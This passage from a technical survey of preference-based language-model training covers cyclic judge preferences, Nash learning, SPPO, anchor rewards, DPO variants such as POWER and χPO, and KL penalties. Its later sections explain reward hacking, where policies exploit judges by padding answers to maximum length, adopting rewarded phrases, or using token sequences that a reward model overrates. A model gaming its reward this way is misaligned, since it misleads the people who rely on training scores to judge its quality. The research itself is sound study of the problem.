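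Using a reward model doesn't avoid the problem, because the model ranks answers by how well they do against an implicit opponent, the distribution that supplied its training samples. Munos and colleagues prove that the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model reproduces each answer's average win rate against that distribution. For example, if half the samples are in style R and a quarter in each of the others, style P gets the highest reward, but if half are in style P, style S does.

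### How often judges are inconsistent

Psychologists have reported circular choices by individuals since Amos Tversky's experiments in 1969, though Munos and colleagues note that researchers still dispute whether people's preferences are truly cyclic. Cycles can also appear in a group whose members are all consistent. Suppose three people rank three answers, from best to worst, as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two people then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A. Preference datasets pool many people's judgements, so group cycles may be the more important kind.

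*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a model judge's preferences were inconsistent when it compared three models' answers to the same AlpacaEval instruction. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, preferences were inconsistent on 4.0% of instructions when the three models differed clearly in quality and 8.5% when they were close in quality. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share was 21% to 23% in every case, close to the 25% that coin flips would produce.

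Part of the cause is position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results reduced GPT-4 Turbo's inconsistency by 17% to 44% compared with random ordering. Some cycles remained even where the order made no difference. Asking the judge to reason before answering reduced position bias but produced more cycles. *ELSPR* (2025) likewise describes the benefit of better prompts as limited, and proposes cleaning the judge's training data instead.

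The cycles mostly disappear when results are averaged over many instructions. Among 20 models, Xu, Ruis and colleagues found no three in which the first beat the second, the second beat the third, and the third beat the first overall, but they did find milder departures from the Bradley-Terry model. GPT-4 Turbo tied with GPT-4o, so under Bradley-Terry it should have beaten Claude 3 Opus as often as GPT-4o did, which was 68% of the time. It won 72%. Such differences are enough to change the order of closely matched models. When each of the 20 models served in turn as the benchmark baseline, only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout.

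The circle of 90% preferences is therefore an extreme case. A strong judge's real preferences look like a single ranking with a small cyclic part. But cycles may be more common in training than on a leaderboard, because training often compares several answers from the same model, and inconsistency was highest between models of similar quality.

### How the opponent's strength scales the signal

Even when the opponent doesn't change the optimum, it affects how fast the policy gets there. If the policy's answer scores g points higher than the opponent's, it wins with probability σ(g). The slope of this curve, σ(g)(1 − σ(g)), is 0.25 at g = 0 and about 0.018 at g = 4.

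Suppose training could improve an answer's score by half a point. This would raise its win probability from 50% to 62% against an equal opponent, but only from 98.2% to 98.9% against an opponent four points weaker. The win-probability curve is symmetrical, so an opponent four points stronger is just as uninformative.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can enlarge these small differences if the reward is an exact probability, but it can't help when the judge reports only a win or a loss. At g = 4, in about 86% of groups of eight, every answer wins its comparison, so they all get the same reward and the policy learns nothing from them. Against an equal opponent, fewer than 1% of groups have eight identical results.

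The fading signal matters more under a KL penalty. A policy that already wins 98.2% of comparisons can gain at most 0.018 in reward, so with a penalty strength of 0.01, any change that raises the KL divergence by more than 1.8 lowers the overall objective. Using the log-odds as the reward removes this problem in principle, because its slope is the same at every gap.

Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, see the flattening as an advantage. Once the policy clearly beats the opponent on a prompt, it gains little more reward by fitting the judge's preferences more closely, so training concentrates on prompts where the two are close. Whether a developer wants this depends on how much they trust the judge at high scores.

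### Nash learning

A developer can also avoid choosing a fixed opponent. Nash learning from human feedback, the method that Munos and colleagues introduced, looks for the policy with the best result against its most dangerous rival:

π* = argmax over π of [min over π′ of P(π beats π′)].

When two copies of the policy play this game against each other and both use π*, neither can gain by changing, so π* is a Nash equilibrium. Because the game is symmetric, π* wins at least half its comparisons against any rival.

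In the three-style example, the equilibrium mixes R, P and S equally. No policy beats it more than half the time, but it wins only 50% against an opponent that always uses R, where P would win 90%. Because the equilibrium guarantees only a win rate of at least 50%, it can score lower on a benchmark with a fixed baseline than a policy trained to beat that baseline. The guarantee also applies only to the preference model used in training, which may not match people's preferences. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the equilibrium without a penalty is to give the best answer every time, which training against a fixed opponent would also reach.

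Munos and colleagues argue that mixing also serves a divided population better. In one of their examples, three groups each hold one strong preference and are otherwise indifferent, and the three preferences form a cycle. If the groups make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, a policy that maximises a Bradley-Terry reward always gives the same answer, and a small shift in the groups' sizes can make it always give a different one. The equilibrium gives the three answers with probabilities of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30, and these change only slightly when the groups' sizes do. However, each user still gets an answer at random instead of the one their own group prefers.

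With a KL penalty on both players, the game has exactly one equilibrium. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies it as a quantal response equilibrium, a concept from economics in which players favour better options without always choosing the best one. The penalty weakens the guarantee that no rival wins more than half of comparisons. With a penalty of strength τ, a rival can win up to ½ + τ · (the rival's KL divergence from the reference model minus the policy's own). At τ = 0.01, a rival whose divergence is larger by 10 could win up to 60% of comparisons.

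### Finding the equilibrium

Training a policy against its latest version doesn't generally lead to the equilibrium, as the cycle from P to S to R shows. Smaller steps may only slow the cycle. Classical algorithms avoid this by averaging all the policies from training, which for a language model means storing many copies.

Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, needs only the current policy and the reference model. Its opponent is a geometric mixture of the two, proportional to π^(1−ητ) · π_ref^(ητ), where η is the step size. They prove that the latest policy approaches the penalised equilibrium, with a KL divergence of at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)) after T updates. For τ = 0.1, the bound falls to 0.1 after about 8,000 updates. They assume exact updates to a table with one probability for each answer. With a real language model, one has to approximate the mixture token by token, which requires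 running both models.

Experiments tested the idea by training models to summarise Reddit posts, varying the weight of the starting model in the opponent. At a weight of 0, the model being trained plays against itself, and at 1 it plays against the fixed starting model. A larger model, PaLM 2 Large, judged the results.

| Weight of the starting model in the opponent | Win rate against the starting model | Win rate against an RLHF-trained model |
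|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 98.9% | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 98.7% | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 98.5% | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 98.2% | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 96.5% | 28.4% |
| 1 (fixed opponent) | 94.3% | 14.8% |

The policy trained only to beat the starting model beat it less often than any of the others did, probably because its training signal faded. At a win rate of 94%, the slope of the win probability is about a fifth of its value against an equal opponent. An opponent that changes during training keeps the comparisons close. The other models score nearly the same in the first column but differ more in the second, which illustrates how little one can learn from a win rate against a weak baseline.

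Munos and colleagues used the same untuned settings for every opponent, and they warn against using the table to judge whether Nash learning or RLHF is better. The uneven order of the middle rows also suggests noise of several points, but the failure of the fixed opponent is too large for noise to explain.

### Self-play preference optimization

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, propose a simpler method, SPPO, in which the opponent is always the policy from the previous round. (SPIN, the earlier self-play method, compares the policy's answers with a fixed dataset and needs no judge.) Each round has three steps:

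1. The current policy π_t writes K answers to each prompt.
2. A preference model compares every answer with every other, which takes on the order of K² queries, and averages the results into a win rate for each answer.
3. Training moves each answer's log-ratio, log(π/π_t), towards η · (win rate − ½).

An answer that wins 70% of its comparisons has a target of +0.2η, and one that wins 30% has a target of −0.2η. DPO sets a target only for the difference between two answers, whereas SPPO sets one for each answer and so trains the model to make a winning answer more likely.

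Wu and colleagues prove that the average of the policies from all T rounds approaches the equilibrium, with an error proportional to 1/√T. The proof does not cover the last policy, which is the one a developer would release. In the three-style example, every exact update moves the policy further from the equal mixture, unless it is there already. Real training runs for only a few rounds, so the guarantee for the average and the drift of the last policy both have little effect.

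With 60,000 prompts and a preference model of only 0.4 billion parameters, SPPO reached a length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score of 28.5% starting from Mistral-7B-Instruct and 38.8% starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Wu and colleagues report that it did better than repeated rounds of DPO on several other benchmarks. But repeated DPO also samples from the latest policy, so the comparison tests SPPO's loss more than its moving opponent. Meng and colleagues reached 40.3% with ordinary DPO, starting from the same Llama model and using labels from the same preference model. According to *S-SPPO* (2026), SPPO's win rates are poorly calibrated as training targets, so its method adjusts them by how similar the winning and losing answers are in meaning.

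Later work clarifies when the last policy can be trusted. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) proves that the simplest update for the penalised game converges quickly if preferences are close to a difference of two scores. If preferences are strongly cyclic, the proof of fast convergence needs an extra penalty for moving away from the latest policy. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) uses the same kind of penalty to stabilise Nash training of image diffusion models.

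*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) involves no training. For each prompt, it samples N answers from the reference model, has a judge compare every pair, and computes the equilibrium among those answers. With 64 answers, this takes 2,016 comparisons per prompt. The quality of the reference model's samples also limits the result.

### Anchor answers from the starting model

A stored answer for each prompt, called an anchor, is a middle option between one fixed opponent and a constantly changing one, and it takes less compute. In Pairwise-RL, a method by Xu, Zuo and colleagues, the reward is the probability that the policy's answer beats the anchor. The judge model scores the pair in both orders and the reward is the average, so an answer identical to the anchor gets exactly 0.5.

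The anchor, called the "ground truth", is the response that a reward model scored highest among several samples from the starting model, not a verified answer. A model with 70 billion parameters averaged 52.3 on internal tests when trained with this method, compared with 50.9 with standard reinforcement learning. Of eight public benchmarks, six improved and two fell, including a coding test that went from 47.4 to 45.9. The two methods used different kinds of reward model, so the gain is not due to the anchor alone.

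A smaller model gave more direct evidence, because in those runs only the choice of anchor changed.

| Anchor | Average score |
|---|---|
| One random sample | 39.2 |
| Worst of 5 | 40.1 |
| Best of 5 | 40.7 |
| Best of 10 | 41.1 |
| Best of 15 | 41.4 |
| Best of 30 | 41.7 |
| Best of 40 | 41.3 |
| Best of 50 | 41.2 |

Better anchors helped up to the best of 30 samples. Xu, Zuo and colleagues attribute the decline beyond that to the reward model, which becomes more likely to pick an answer it overrates with more samples. The slope of the win probability may explain why the best of 5 did better than the worst of 5. Both anchors start about equally far from the policy's typical answer, but as the policy improves, it moves toward the strong anchor and away from the weak one.

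More surprisingly, the worst of five samples worked better as the opponent than a single random sample. Xu, Zuo and colleagues point out that a random sample is good on some prompts and bad on others, so the same reward means different things on different prompts. If scores are normally distributed, the best or worst of five varies about a third less than a single sample. However, most of the steps in the table are under half a point, and Xu, Zuo and colleagues report no repeated runs, so only the broad pattern is reliable.

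### Counting wins against several anchors

Many newer judge models generate reasoning before choosing an answer, and then assign a probability close to 1 to their choice. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *RRC* that 88% of the probabilities from a judge that rated single answers were below 0.1 or above 0.9. Probabilities this extreme give little information about how much better one answer is than another. Their method, ranking-based reward construction, therefore counts an answer's wins over several rivals.

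Wang, Zhu and colleagues tried two sources of opponents. In one version, the policy's eight samples for a prompt compete with each other. In the other, each sample competes with eight anchors that a fixed reference policy generated in advance. The baseline used the judge's probability that a sample beats one answer from the current policy. The results below are for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that reasons before answering, with a judge of the same size. They replaced AlpacaEval's usual judge, so the scores can't be compared with those in other papers.

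| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard, version 2 | MATH-500 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of beating one current answer | 35.8% | 7.8% | 41.2% | 10.5 hours |
| Wins among the policy's own samples | 38.7% | 9.0% | 46.4% | 13.2 hours |
| Wins over eight fixed anchors | 39.4% | 11.0% | 47.8% | 10.6 hours |

Extra calls to the judge don't explain the gain over the baseline. With a smaller judge and an equal number of calls, the probability method reached at most 32.8% on AlpacaEval 2, while counting wins reached about 36%.

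The source of the rivals mattered less. On the Llama model, training against fixed anchors did better than training against the policy's own samples in 16 of 20 comparisons, which covered two judge sizes and policies with and without reasoning, but 13 of the 20 differences were under one point. Using more anchors also helped, though most of the benefit came from the first 8 or 16. At 256 anchors, performance levelled off or fell slightly, perhaps because so many samples from one model repeat each other.

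Wang, Zhu and colleagues argue that fixed anchors are better in principle, because opponents sampled from the current policy improve along with it, so the standard keeps rising. But all the answers in a group are compared with equally improved opponents, and GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so much of that effect cancels. Opponents from the current policy also keep the comparisons close, while fixed anchors stop being useful once the policy beats all of them.

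Whether anchors save computation also depends on the settings. Comparing eight samples with each other takes 28 comparisons, while comparing each of them with eight anchors takes 64. For eight samples, using anchors takes fewer comparisons only when there are at most three anchors, so the shorter training time in the table must come from how the system organised the work.

In the version where samples compete with each other, a judge may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so a ranking by win counts can conflict with individual results. Wang, Zhu and colleagues resolve these conflicts by searching for the ranking that contradicts the fewest judgements. Leaving out this step lowered AlpacaEval 2 scores by 0.6 points with a 3-billion-parameter judge and by 1.9 points with the larger judge.

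### Direct and indirect training for win rate

Zhang and Ranganath compared methods that optimise win rate directly with two indirect methods, supervised fine-tuning on winners and DPO. One might expect the direct methods to achieve the highest win rates.

For fine-tuning on winners, they derive the exact result to expect. Suppose the starting model writes both answers in each pair and the new model learns the distribution of winners perfectly. Its win rate against the starting model is then

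0.5 + 2 · Var[average win probability of an answer],

where the variance is over the starting model's answers to a prompt, averaged over prompts. In the three-answer example with π_ref = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), answers A, B and C beat a random answer from the starting model with probabilities of 0.70, 0.55 and 0.39. The variance is 0.0148, so fine-tuning on the winners gives a win rate of only 53.0%.

The model improves only if its answers differ in quality, and its win rate can then reach at most two-thirds. It reaches this limit when the variance is largest, which happens when the judge is always certain and no two answers tie. A stricter filter raises the limit, so training on the best of eight answers, for example, allows a win rate of up to eight-ninths. Because improvement depends on differences in quality, Zhang and Ranganath recommend making the samples more varied before collecting judgements.

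DPO has no such limit, but its loss is an unreliable guide to win rate. The policies (0.6, 0.03, 0.37) and (0.02, 0.001, 0.979), which had the same DPO loss in an earlier example, have win rates of 58% and 40% against the starting model. Fresh samples from the policy would reveal the difference in how often each one writes C. But Zhang and Ranganath show that even then the loss and the win rate can move in opposite directions, because the loss measures how well the policy predicts judgements, not how often it wins. They suggest measuring win rate directly to decide when to stop training.

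Direct optimisation has neither weakness in theory, but it did worse than expected in their experiments. They trained Pythia 2.8B on two datasets with the starting model as the opponent, and varied the function h, the strength of the KL penalty and the source of the preference probabilities. In some runs, these probabilities came from the same judge that later measured the win rates, but even this perfect information about preferences did not reliably help. No choice of h was consistently best.

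The final win rate correlated with how far training had reduced the loss (rank correlation, p = 0.00008), but tests found no significant effect of the penalty strength, the source of the probabilities or the choice of h. The correlation is partly expected, because the loss in these runs is itself built from a win rate. More worryingly, 19 of the 72 combinations ended with a win rate below 50%, so in those cases the model would have done better without training.

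Zhang and Ranganath conclude that the methods with the best objectives are the hardest to optimise. They rank RLHF first in theory, followed by DPO and then supervised fine-tuning, but the order reverses for ease of training. All their runs of direct methods used one reinforcement-learning algorithm, PPO, on one small model, so a better optimiser could change the practical order. For now, they advise running direct methods with several random seeds.

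## How a model can exploit a weak baseline

A policy exploits a comparison when its score on the training comparison rises without an improvement in what the comparison was supposed to measure. The literature usually calls this reward hacking. It can happen when the opponent has a predictable flaw, when chosen and rejected samples come from different sources, when some answers appear too rarely in the data, or when the KL penalty is too weak where the reward is wrong.

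### An opponent with a predictable flaw

Suppose the policy and its opponent both write short answers of equal quality. The judge would give the policy 3 more points for adding detail and 1 more for checking its facts. Under the Bradley-Terry model, adding detail raises the policy's win rate from 50% to 95%, and checking facts as well raises it only to 98%. If both already wrote detailed answers of equal quality, checking facts would raise the policy's win rate from 50% to 73%, a gain about eight times as large. Training against the terse opponent therefore teaches the policy very little besides adding detail.

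A model that wins by adding detail is exploiting a weak baseline only if readers don't want that detail. Judges tend to overvalue detail, as Dubois and colleagues found when they prompted GPT-4 Turbo for more detailed answers.

The choice of baseline can change how models rank. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model of the same name for emotionally supportive conversation, starting from a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-32B. They compared several models on a fixed set of conversations. In the table, each row is a baseline and each column shows how often a model beat it. The figures in the Echo-N1 row are 100% minus Echo-N1's own win rates, which assumes no ties.

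| Baseline | Qwen3-32B | Fine-tuned Qwen3-32B | Doubao 1.5 Character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 27.4% | 21.2% | 18.4% |
| Echo-N1 | 20.1% | 34.1% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | – | 35.2% | 41.3% |

The fine-tuned model ranks first of the three when the baseline is Echo-N1 and second when it is Kimi-K2, but falls behind Doubao, a commercial role-play model, when it is Qwen3-32B. The size of Echo-N1's improvement also depends on the opponent. Echo-N1 beats Qwen3-32B 79.9% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it should then beat Kimi-K2 in 60% of comparisons, but it wins only 38.0%.

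Zhang and colleagues also suspected that models were copying the style of the human-written conversation history in this test, so they built a second test of 30 simulated conversations without such a history. Echo-N1 succeeded in 14 of them, Doubao in 4 and Qwen3-32B in none, although Qwen3-32B had beaten Doubao in 58.7% of the fixed comparisons.

### A better reference answer delays the problem

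In the same project, Zhang and colleagues tested whether a good reference answer prevents exploitation during training. They fine-tuned WorldPM-72B, a reward model that gives each answer a single score, on pairs in which the chosen answer was usually longer. When they used its scores as the reward, the policy began to write increasingly long answers after about 3,000 training samples, eventually reaching the maximum length. When they instead rewarded the policy for the probability that its answer beat a high-scoring answer from the dataset, the problem still occurred, beginning after about 4,000 samples.

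The mathematics predicts a delay if the probability is calculated from the difference between the two scores in the usual way. The reward is then σ(policy's score − reference's score), which still rises whenever extra length raises the policy's score. The reference answer only determines where the curve flattens. A policy that is already 4 points ahead gains almost nothing from another paragraph, so the incentive to write longer answers weakens, but the reward model still scores the longest answer highest. Rounding the probability to a win or loss also delayed the problem.

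Replacing the judge worked better. The new judge reasoned about the user's needs before comparing an answer with the reference, and the reward then grew steadily without a jump in length. These runs also included a second reward for sounding human, so the new judge may not fully explain the improvement. Zhang and colleagues also removed prompts on which the starting policy already beat the reference answer reliably, which keeps more of the comparisons close.

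### Chosen and rejected samples from different sources

WorldPM's preference for length came from how the pairs were made. The chosen answers were polished rewrites and the rejected ones were low-rated drafts, so length was a good predictor of which answer was chosen. Any difference between the two sources can become a predictor in the same way.

Suppose 90% of the chosen samples open with a friendly phrase and 70% are correct, while 10% of the rejected samples have the phrase and 60% are correct, and that the phrase and correctness are independent. By the ratio formula for the DPO optimum, the phrase adds ln 81 ≈ 4.4 to the reward, while correctness adds only ln 1.56 ≈ 0.44. If the reference model uses the phrase half the time and is right 65% of the time, then at β = 1 the optimal policy increases use of the phrase from 50% to 99%, but accuracy only from 65% to 74%.

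In the bold-heading experiment by Geng and colleagues, the chosen answers had one extra heading, and the model learned to put headings almost everywhere. This is close to a controlled test of the effect, but it isolates one visible feature. Real sources differ in many features at once, and some of those differences are differences in quality.

High accuracy on held-out pairs does little to prevent a policy from exploiting a judge. WorldPM picked the chosen answer in 98.0% of test pairs, but in only 78.3% when another model, Kimi-K2, had written the candidates. The judge that reasoned first fell by a similar amount, from 93.3% to 69.0%, yet training with it stayed stable. A drop in accuracy on unfamiliar sources therefore doesn't reliably predict which judge a policy will exploit.

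Echo-N1's reward for sounding human is a stranger example, because the judge's only task was to tell human replies from machine ones. One version of the judge was given only the reply. It correctly labelled 90.8% of test items and 90.6% of a harder set, which Zhang and colleagues had collected from a policy whose replies earlier judges had misclassified. A second version, which was also given the preceding conversation, correctly labelled 89.5% of the test items but only 31.3% of the harder set.

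The order of the two judges reversed in training. With the first judge, the policy learned to write natural-sounding replies that ignored the logic of the conversation, so only the second judge was usable. To make the second judge use context, the team had replaced the last reply in human conversations with a machine-written one and swapped the final user messages of different conversations.

The simplest remedy is to draw both samples from the same model and have a judge choose between them. If the friendly phrase is equally common in the chosen and rejected samples, its ratio is 1 and it earns no reward. This doesn't help if the judge favors responses that contain the phrase.

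### Two errors from thin coverage

Exploitation can also begin when the judge is unbiased but a label is wrong by chance. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) describe two such cases in *Sail into the Headwind*. In *Type I reward hacking*, a bad answer that rarely appears in the data looks good by chance, and training makes it more likely. In *Type II*, a good but rare answer looks bad by chance, and training makes it less likely.

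Their Type I example has three answers. A has a true reward of 1, while B and C have 0, and the reference model gives all three the same probability. The dataset has N comparisons, each between A and C with probability 1/N and otherwise between A and B.

1. The chance that C appears in exactly one comparison is at least 1/e, or 37%.
2. Under the Bradley-Terry model, C wins that comparison with probability σ(−1), or 27%.
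3. In at least 10% of datasets, then, C appears once and wins.

Rashidinejad and Tian consider only policies in which no answer is more than e (about 2.72) times as likely as another. The best such policy gives A 58% of the probability. After the unlucky label, DPO, SimPO, and IPO (a variant of DPO with a squared loss) all give A and C 42% each. Changing β doesn't help, because the single comparison that includes C always has a lower loss when C is more likely, and no other comparison offsets this.

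In the Type II example, C is the only good answer, and the reference model already gives it a 58% probability. C again appears in one comparison, and this time it loses. DPO then makes all three answers equally likely, so the average reward falls from 0.58 to 0.33. Adding supervised training on the chosen samples does not prevent this.

These proofs describe the minimum of the loss and assume that the correct parameters for A and B are known in advance. One comparison among thousands contributes very little to the gradient, and a developer who stops after one or two passes over the data may never get near that minimum. The risk is greater if many similar rare answers share parameters and have similar labelling errors.

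### POWER and dynamic labels

Rashidinejad and Tian's remedy for Type I is a method called POWER. It assumes the least favourable reward function that still fits the preferences reasonably well and looks for the policy that does best under it. In practice this becomes a loss on each pair. With ℓ(y) for an answer's average log-probability per token, the loss is

−log σ(β[ℓ(y_w) − ℓ(y_l) + 1/|y_w| − 1/|y_l|]) − ηβ · ℓ(y_w).

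This is close to SimPO plus supervised training on the chosen sample, with no reference model. The supervised term solves the Type I example. C is the chosen sample in only one in N comparisons, so the term lowers C's probability whenever the policy generates C more than 1/N of the time. With N = 100, any η above 0.05 recovers the best policy.

Rashidinejad and Tian prove that POWER's shortfall against any policy the data cover well shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. They assume bounded rewards, Bradley-Terry preferences and a class of reward functions that includes the true one. Turning the worst-case problem into a single loss requires further regularity conditions.

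POWER still fails in the Type II example, so the paper adds *dynamic labels*. The training target for a recorded winner starts at 1 and drifts towards the probability that the policy gives to that result. For a rare pair, the target reaches the policy's prediction before the policy has moved much, whereas the policy learns from a common pair before the target gets there.

When all the labels for a pair agree, the equations have a simple solution in which the change in the policy's log-odds equals k(1 − target). Here k is the learning rate times the pair's share of the data, divided by the speed at which the target drifts. If the policy starts by giving the recorded winner a 27% chance, training ends with that chance at 28% when k = 0.1 and at 96% when k = 100. The method gives a rare correct label as little influence as a rare mistake, so on those pairs it is only as good as the starting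 model. Almost every pair in a text dataset occurs only once, so a "common" pair has to mean one of many similar pairs that push the same parameters in the same direction.

They tested both methods on Llama-3-8B. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and POWER-DL is POWER with dynamic labels.

| Prompts and source of the answers | DPO | SimPO | POWER | POWER-DL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
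| HelpSteer2, existing answers (base model) | 18.5% | 25.4% | 29.6% | 31.5% |
| HelpSteer2, the model's own answers (instruct model) | 40.9% | 43.2% | 43.5% | 47.2% |
| UltraFeedback, existing answers (base model) | 22.5% | 24.4% | 23.7% | 27.0% |
| UltraFeedback, the model's own answers (instruct model) | 44.2% | 43.2% | 46.9% | 49.0% |

Dynamic labels added 2 to 4 points in every setting. POWER alone was less consistent and did slightly worse than SimPO in one of the four settings. On GSM8K, SimPO lowered the starting model's score in all four, by 1.0 to 13.7 points, while POWER-DL's effect ranged from a loss of 0.6 to a gain of 7.1. These results show that the method works well on benchmarks, but not that it works by correcting thinly covered pairs, since the experiments didn't measure which pairs were thinly covered.

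### Distilled and pessimistic reward models

Two other remedies use a separate reward model. One is reward-model distillation, which Fisch and colleagues proposed in 2024. It trains the policy until its implicit reward gap on a pair equals the gap that the reward model assigns. This gives the margin a definite target, unlike DPO's loss on a pair with one label. If the reward model scores C only 0.2 above A, the policy's margin should grow until it exceeds the reference margin by 0.2/β, then stop. However, the reward model is trained on the same limited data, so distillation helps only if the reward model generalises better than the policy does.

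A pessimistic reward model lowers the score of answers whose reward is uncertain. Suppose three reward models score a common answer 2, 2 and 2, and a rare one 6, 0 and 0. The averages are equal, but the common answer's minimum is 2 points higher. Rashidinejad and Tian note that such ensembles reduce reward hacking but are not enough to stop it. One likely reason is that models trained on the same pairs make the same mistakes. If all three give a long answer the same inflated score, the minimum will be as wrong as the average.

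### Why the KL penalty allows large changes

The KL penalty is meant to guard against these errors by keeping the policy near the reference model, where the reward is more reliable. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the penalty is too weak to do this. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the KL-penalised optimum can multiply an answer's probability by up to about exp(R/β), which is a factor of about 22,000 for R = 1 and β = 0.1. The penalty grows only with the logarithm of the ratio π/π_ref, so a very large ratio is penalised little more than a moderate one.

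Their alternative adds a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the average of π/π_ref itself. The largest possible factor is then about 1 + R/β, or 11 in the same example. The resulting method, χPO, differs from DPO in one line, which replaces log(π/π_ref) in the loss with

π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref).

χPO keeps the logarithm because an optimum under the chi-squared penalty alone can give some answers zero probability, and the derivation of DPO does not hold in that case. χPO also clips the difference between the two answers' values.

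The paper illustrates the effect with an example of 100 preference pairs. The reference model writes answer A half the time, B and C 0.5% of the time each, and poor answers otherwise. A has a reward of 0.5, one of B and C has a reward of 1, and every other answer has 0. About 13% of datasets contain neither B nor C, so nothing in them indicates which of the two is good. Suppose B is good and the fitted reward function happens to favour C. At β = 0.1, DPO's optimal policy writes C 60% of the time and A 40%, for an average reward of 0.20, which is worse than the reference model's 0.26. χPO's optimal policy writes A 93% of the time and C 3%, for an average of 0.47.

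Rashidinejad and Tian object that this example changes the probability of answers that never appear in the data, which would not happen if gradient descent adjusted each answer separately. Huang and colleagues attribute the change to shared parameters. The example allows only two possible reward functions, so evidence about some answers also determines the estimated rewards of others. Neural networks also share parameters across answers, but far less rigidly.

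### What the chi-squared guarantee requires

Huang and colleagues prove that χPO's average reward falls short of any other policy's by at most an amount proportional to √(C/n), where n is the number of pairs. C is the other policy's average of π/π_ref, which measures how well the reference model covers that policy. The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that rewards and implicit rewards are bounded, that the reference model wrote both answers in every pair, and that the set of possible policies includes the penalised optimum. DPO's comparable guarantee depends on the worst-covered policy in the set.

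Even the better guarantee is demanding for long texts. C is at least exp(KL), so a policy with a KL divergence of 10 from the reference model has a C above 22,000. The bound also contains a factor of exp(2R), and the best β depends on quantities that a developer can't observe. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can achieve this kind of guarantee without the Bradley-Terry assumption.

Their experiment trained Pythia 1B to summarise Reddit posts, with GPT-4o as the judge.

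| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At their best settings, the two methods perform about equally well, given standard errors of 1.3 and 2.1 points. However, a badly chosen β or too much training harms χPO much less than the other method.

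The assumption about where the pairs come from seems to matter. In Rashidinejad and Tian's tests with existing answers, χPO scored 11.1% and 13.2% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 18.5% and 22.5% for DPO. With the model's own answers, χPO scored 42.1% and 44.3%, compared with 40.9% and 44.2% for DPO. They also construct a three-answer example in which one unlucky label makes χPO fail at any β up to 1/3. They acknowledge that this doesn't contradict the theorem, because the reference model did not write their data, but they point out that developers often use such data.

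### Reward errors with heavy tails

Even unlimited comparison pairs would not help if the reward model makes rare but enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the reward as U = V + X, where V is an answer's true value and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. The paper proves that if the rewards of the reference model's answers are heavy-tailed, then for any reward target and any positive KL limit, some policy has an average reward above the target and a KL divergence from the reference model below the limit.

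Suppose the error in the reward exceeds t with probability 1/t² (for t above 1). A policy copies the reference model, except that one answer in 100,000 has an error above a million. The average reward rises by about 20, and the KL divergence is about 0.00015. The true value of the answers hardly changes, because 99,999 out of 100,000 are the same as before. If the error exceeded t with probability e^(−t), the same change to the policy would give a KL divergence of about 10.

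The formula for the KL-penalised optimum also fails here, because it divides by the reference model's average of exp(U/β), which is infinite at every β when the reward is heavy-tailed.

The result is much more favourable with light tails. If V and X are independent and both light-tailed, V has no upper limit and U has a continuous distribution, then the optimal policy's true value grows without limit as β approaches zero. Kwa and colleagues concede that the independence assumption probably fails in practice. For example, a reward model that overvalues length makes larger errors on detailed answers, which may also be better.

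One study looked for heavy tails in two open reward models by scoring random text, and also used one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, to score answers from Llama 2 7B Chat. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, and one was ambiguous. The study then searched for token sequences that Starling scores too highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's answers, but Llama would almost never generate it. Using it for 1% of answers would produce a KL divergence of 13 and raise the average reward by about 0.02.

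The theorem is therefore more a reason to worry about future reward models than evidence of a problem in these two. It also proves only that bad policies with high scores exist, and training may not find them. Using a bounded reward, such as a probability of winning (always between 0 and 1), avoids the problem.

### Reward hacking relative to a reference policy

Deciding whether a policy is reward hacking requires a standard for how well it should have done. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses the reference policy as that standard. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward (r > 0) on the reference policy's behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

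In one traffic simulation, high average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey times when cars drive as people do. But a policy trained to maximize average speed stops cars on the motorway's entry ramps. This keeps traffic on the motorway moving fast, but the cars on the ramps never reach their destinations.

The definition excludes a proxy that was never related to the goal and a policy that merely falls short of the best possible result. Whether a policy counts as hacking also depends on the reference policy. A policy that improves slightly on a poor reference model is not hacking, even if most of its proxy gain is spurious.

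They prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. With both gains measured in standard deviations under the reference policy,

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)],

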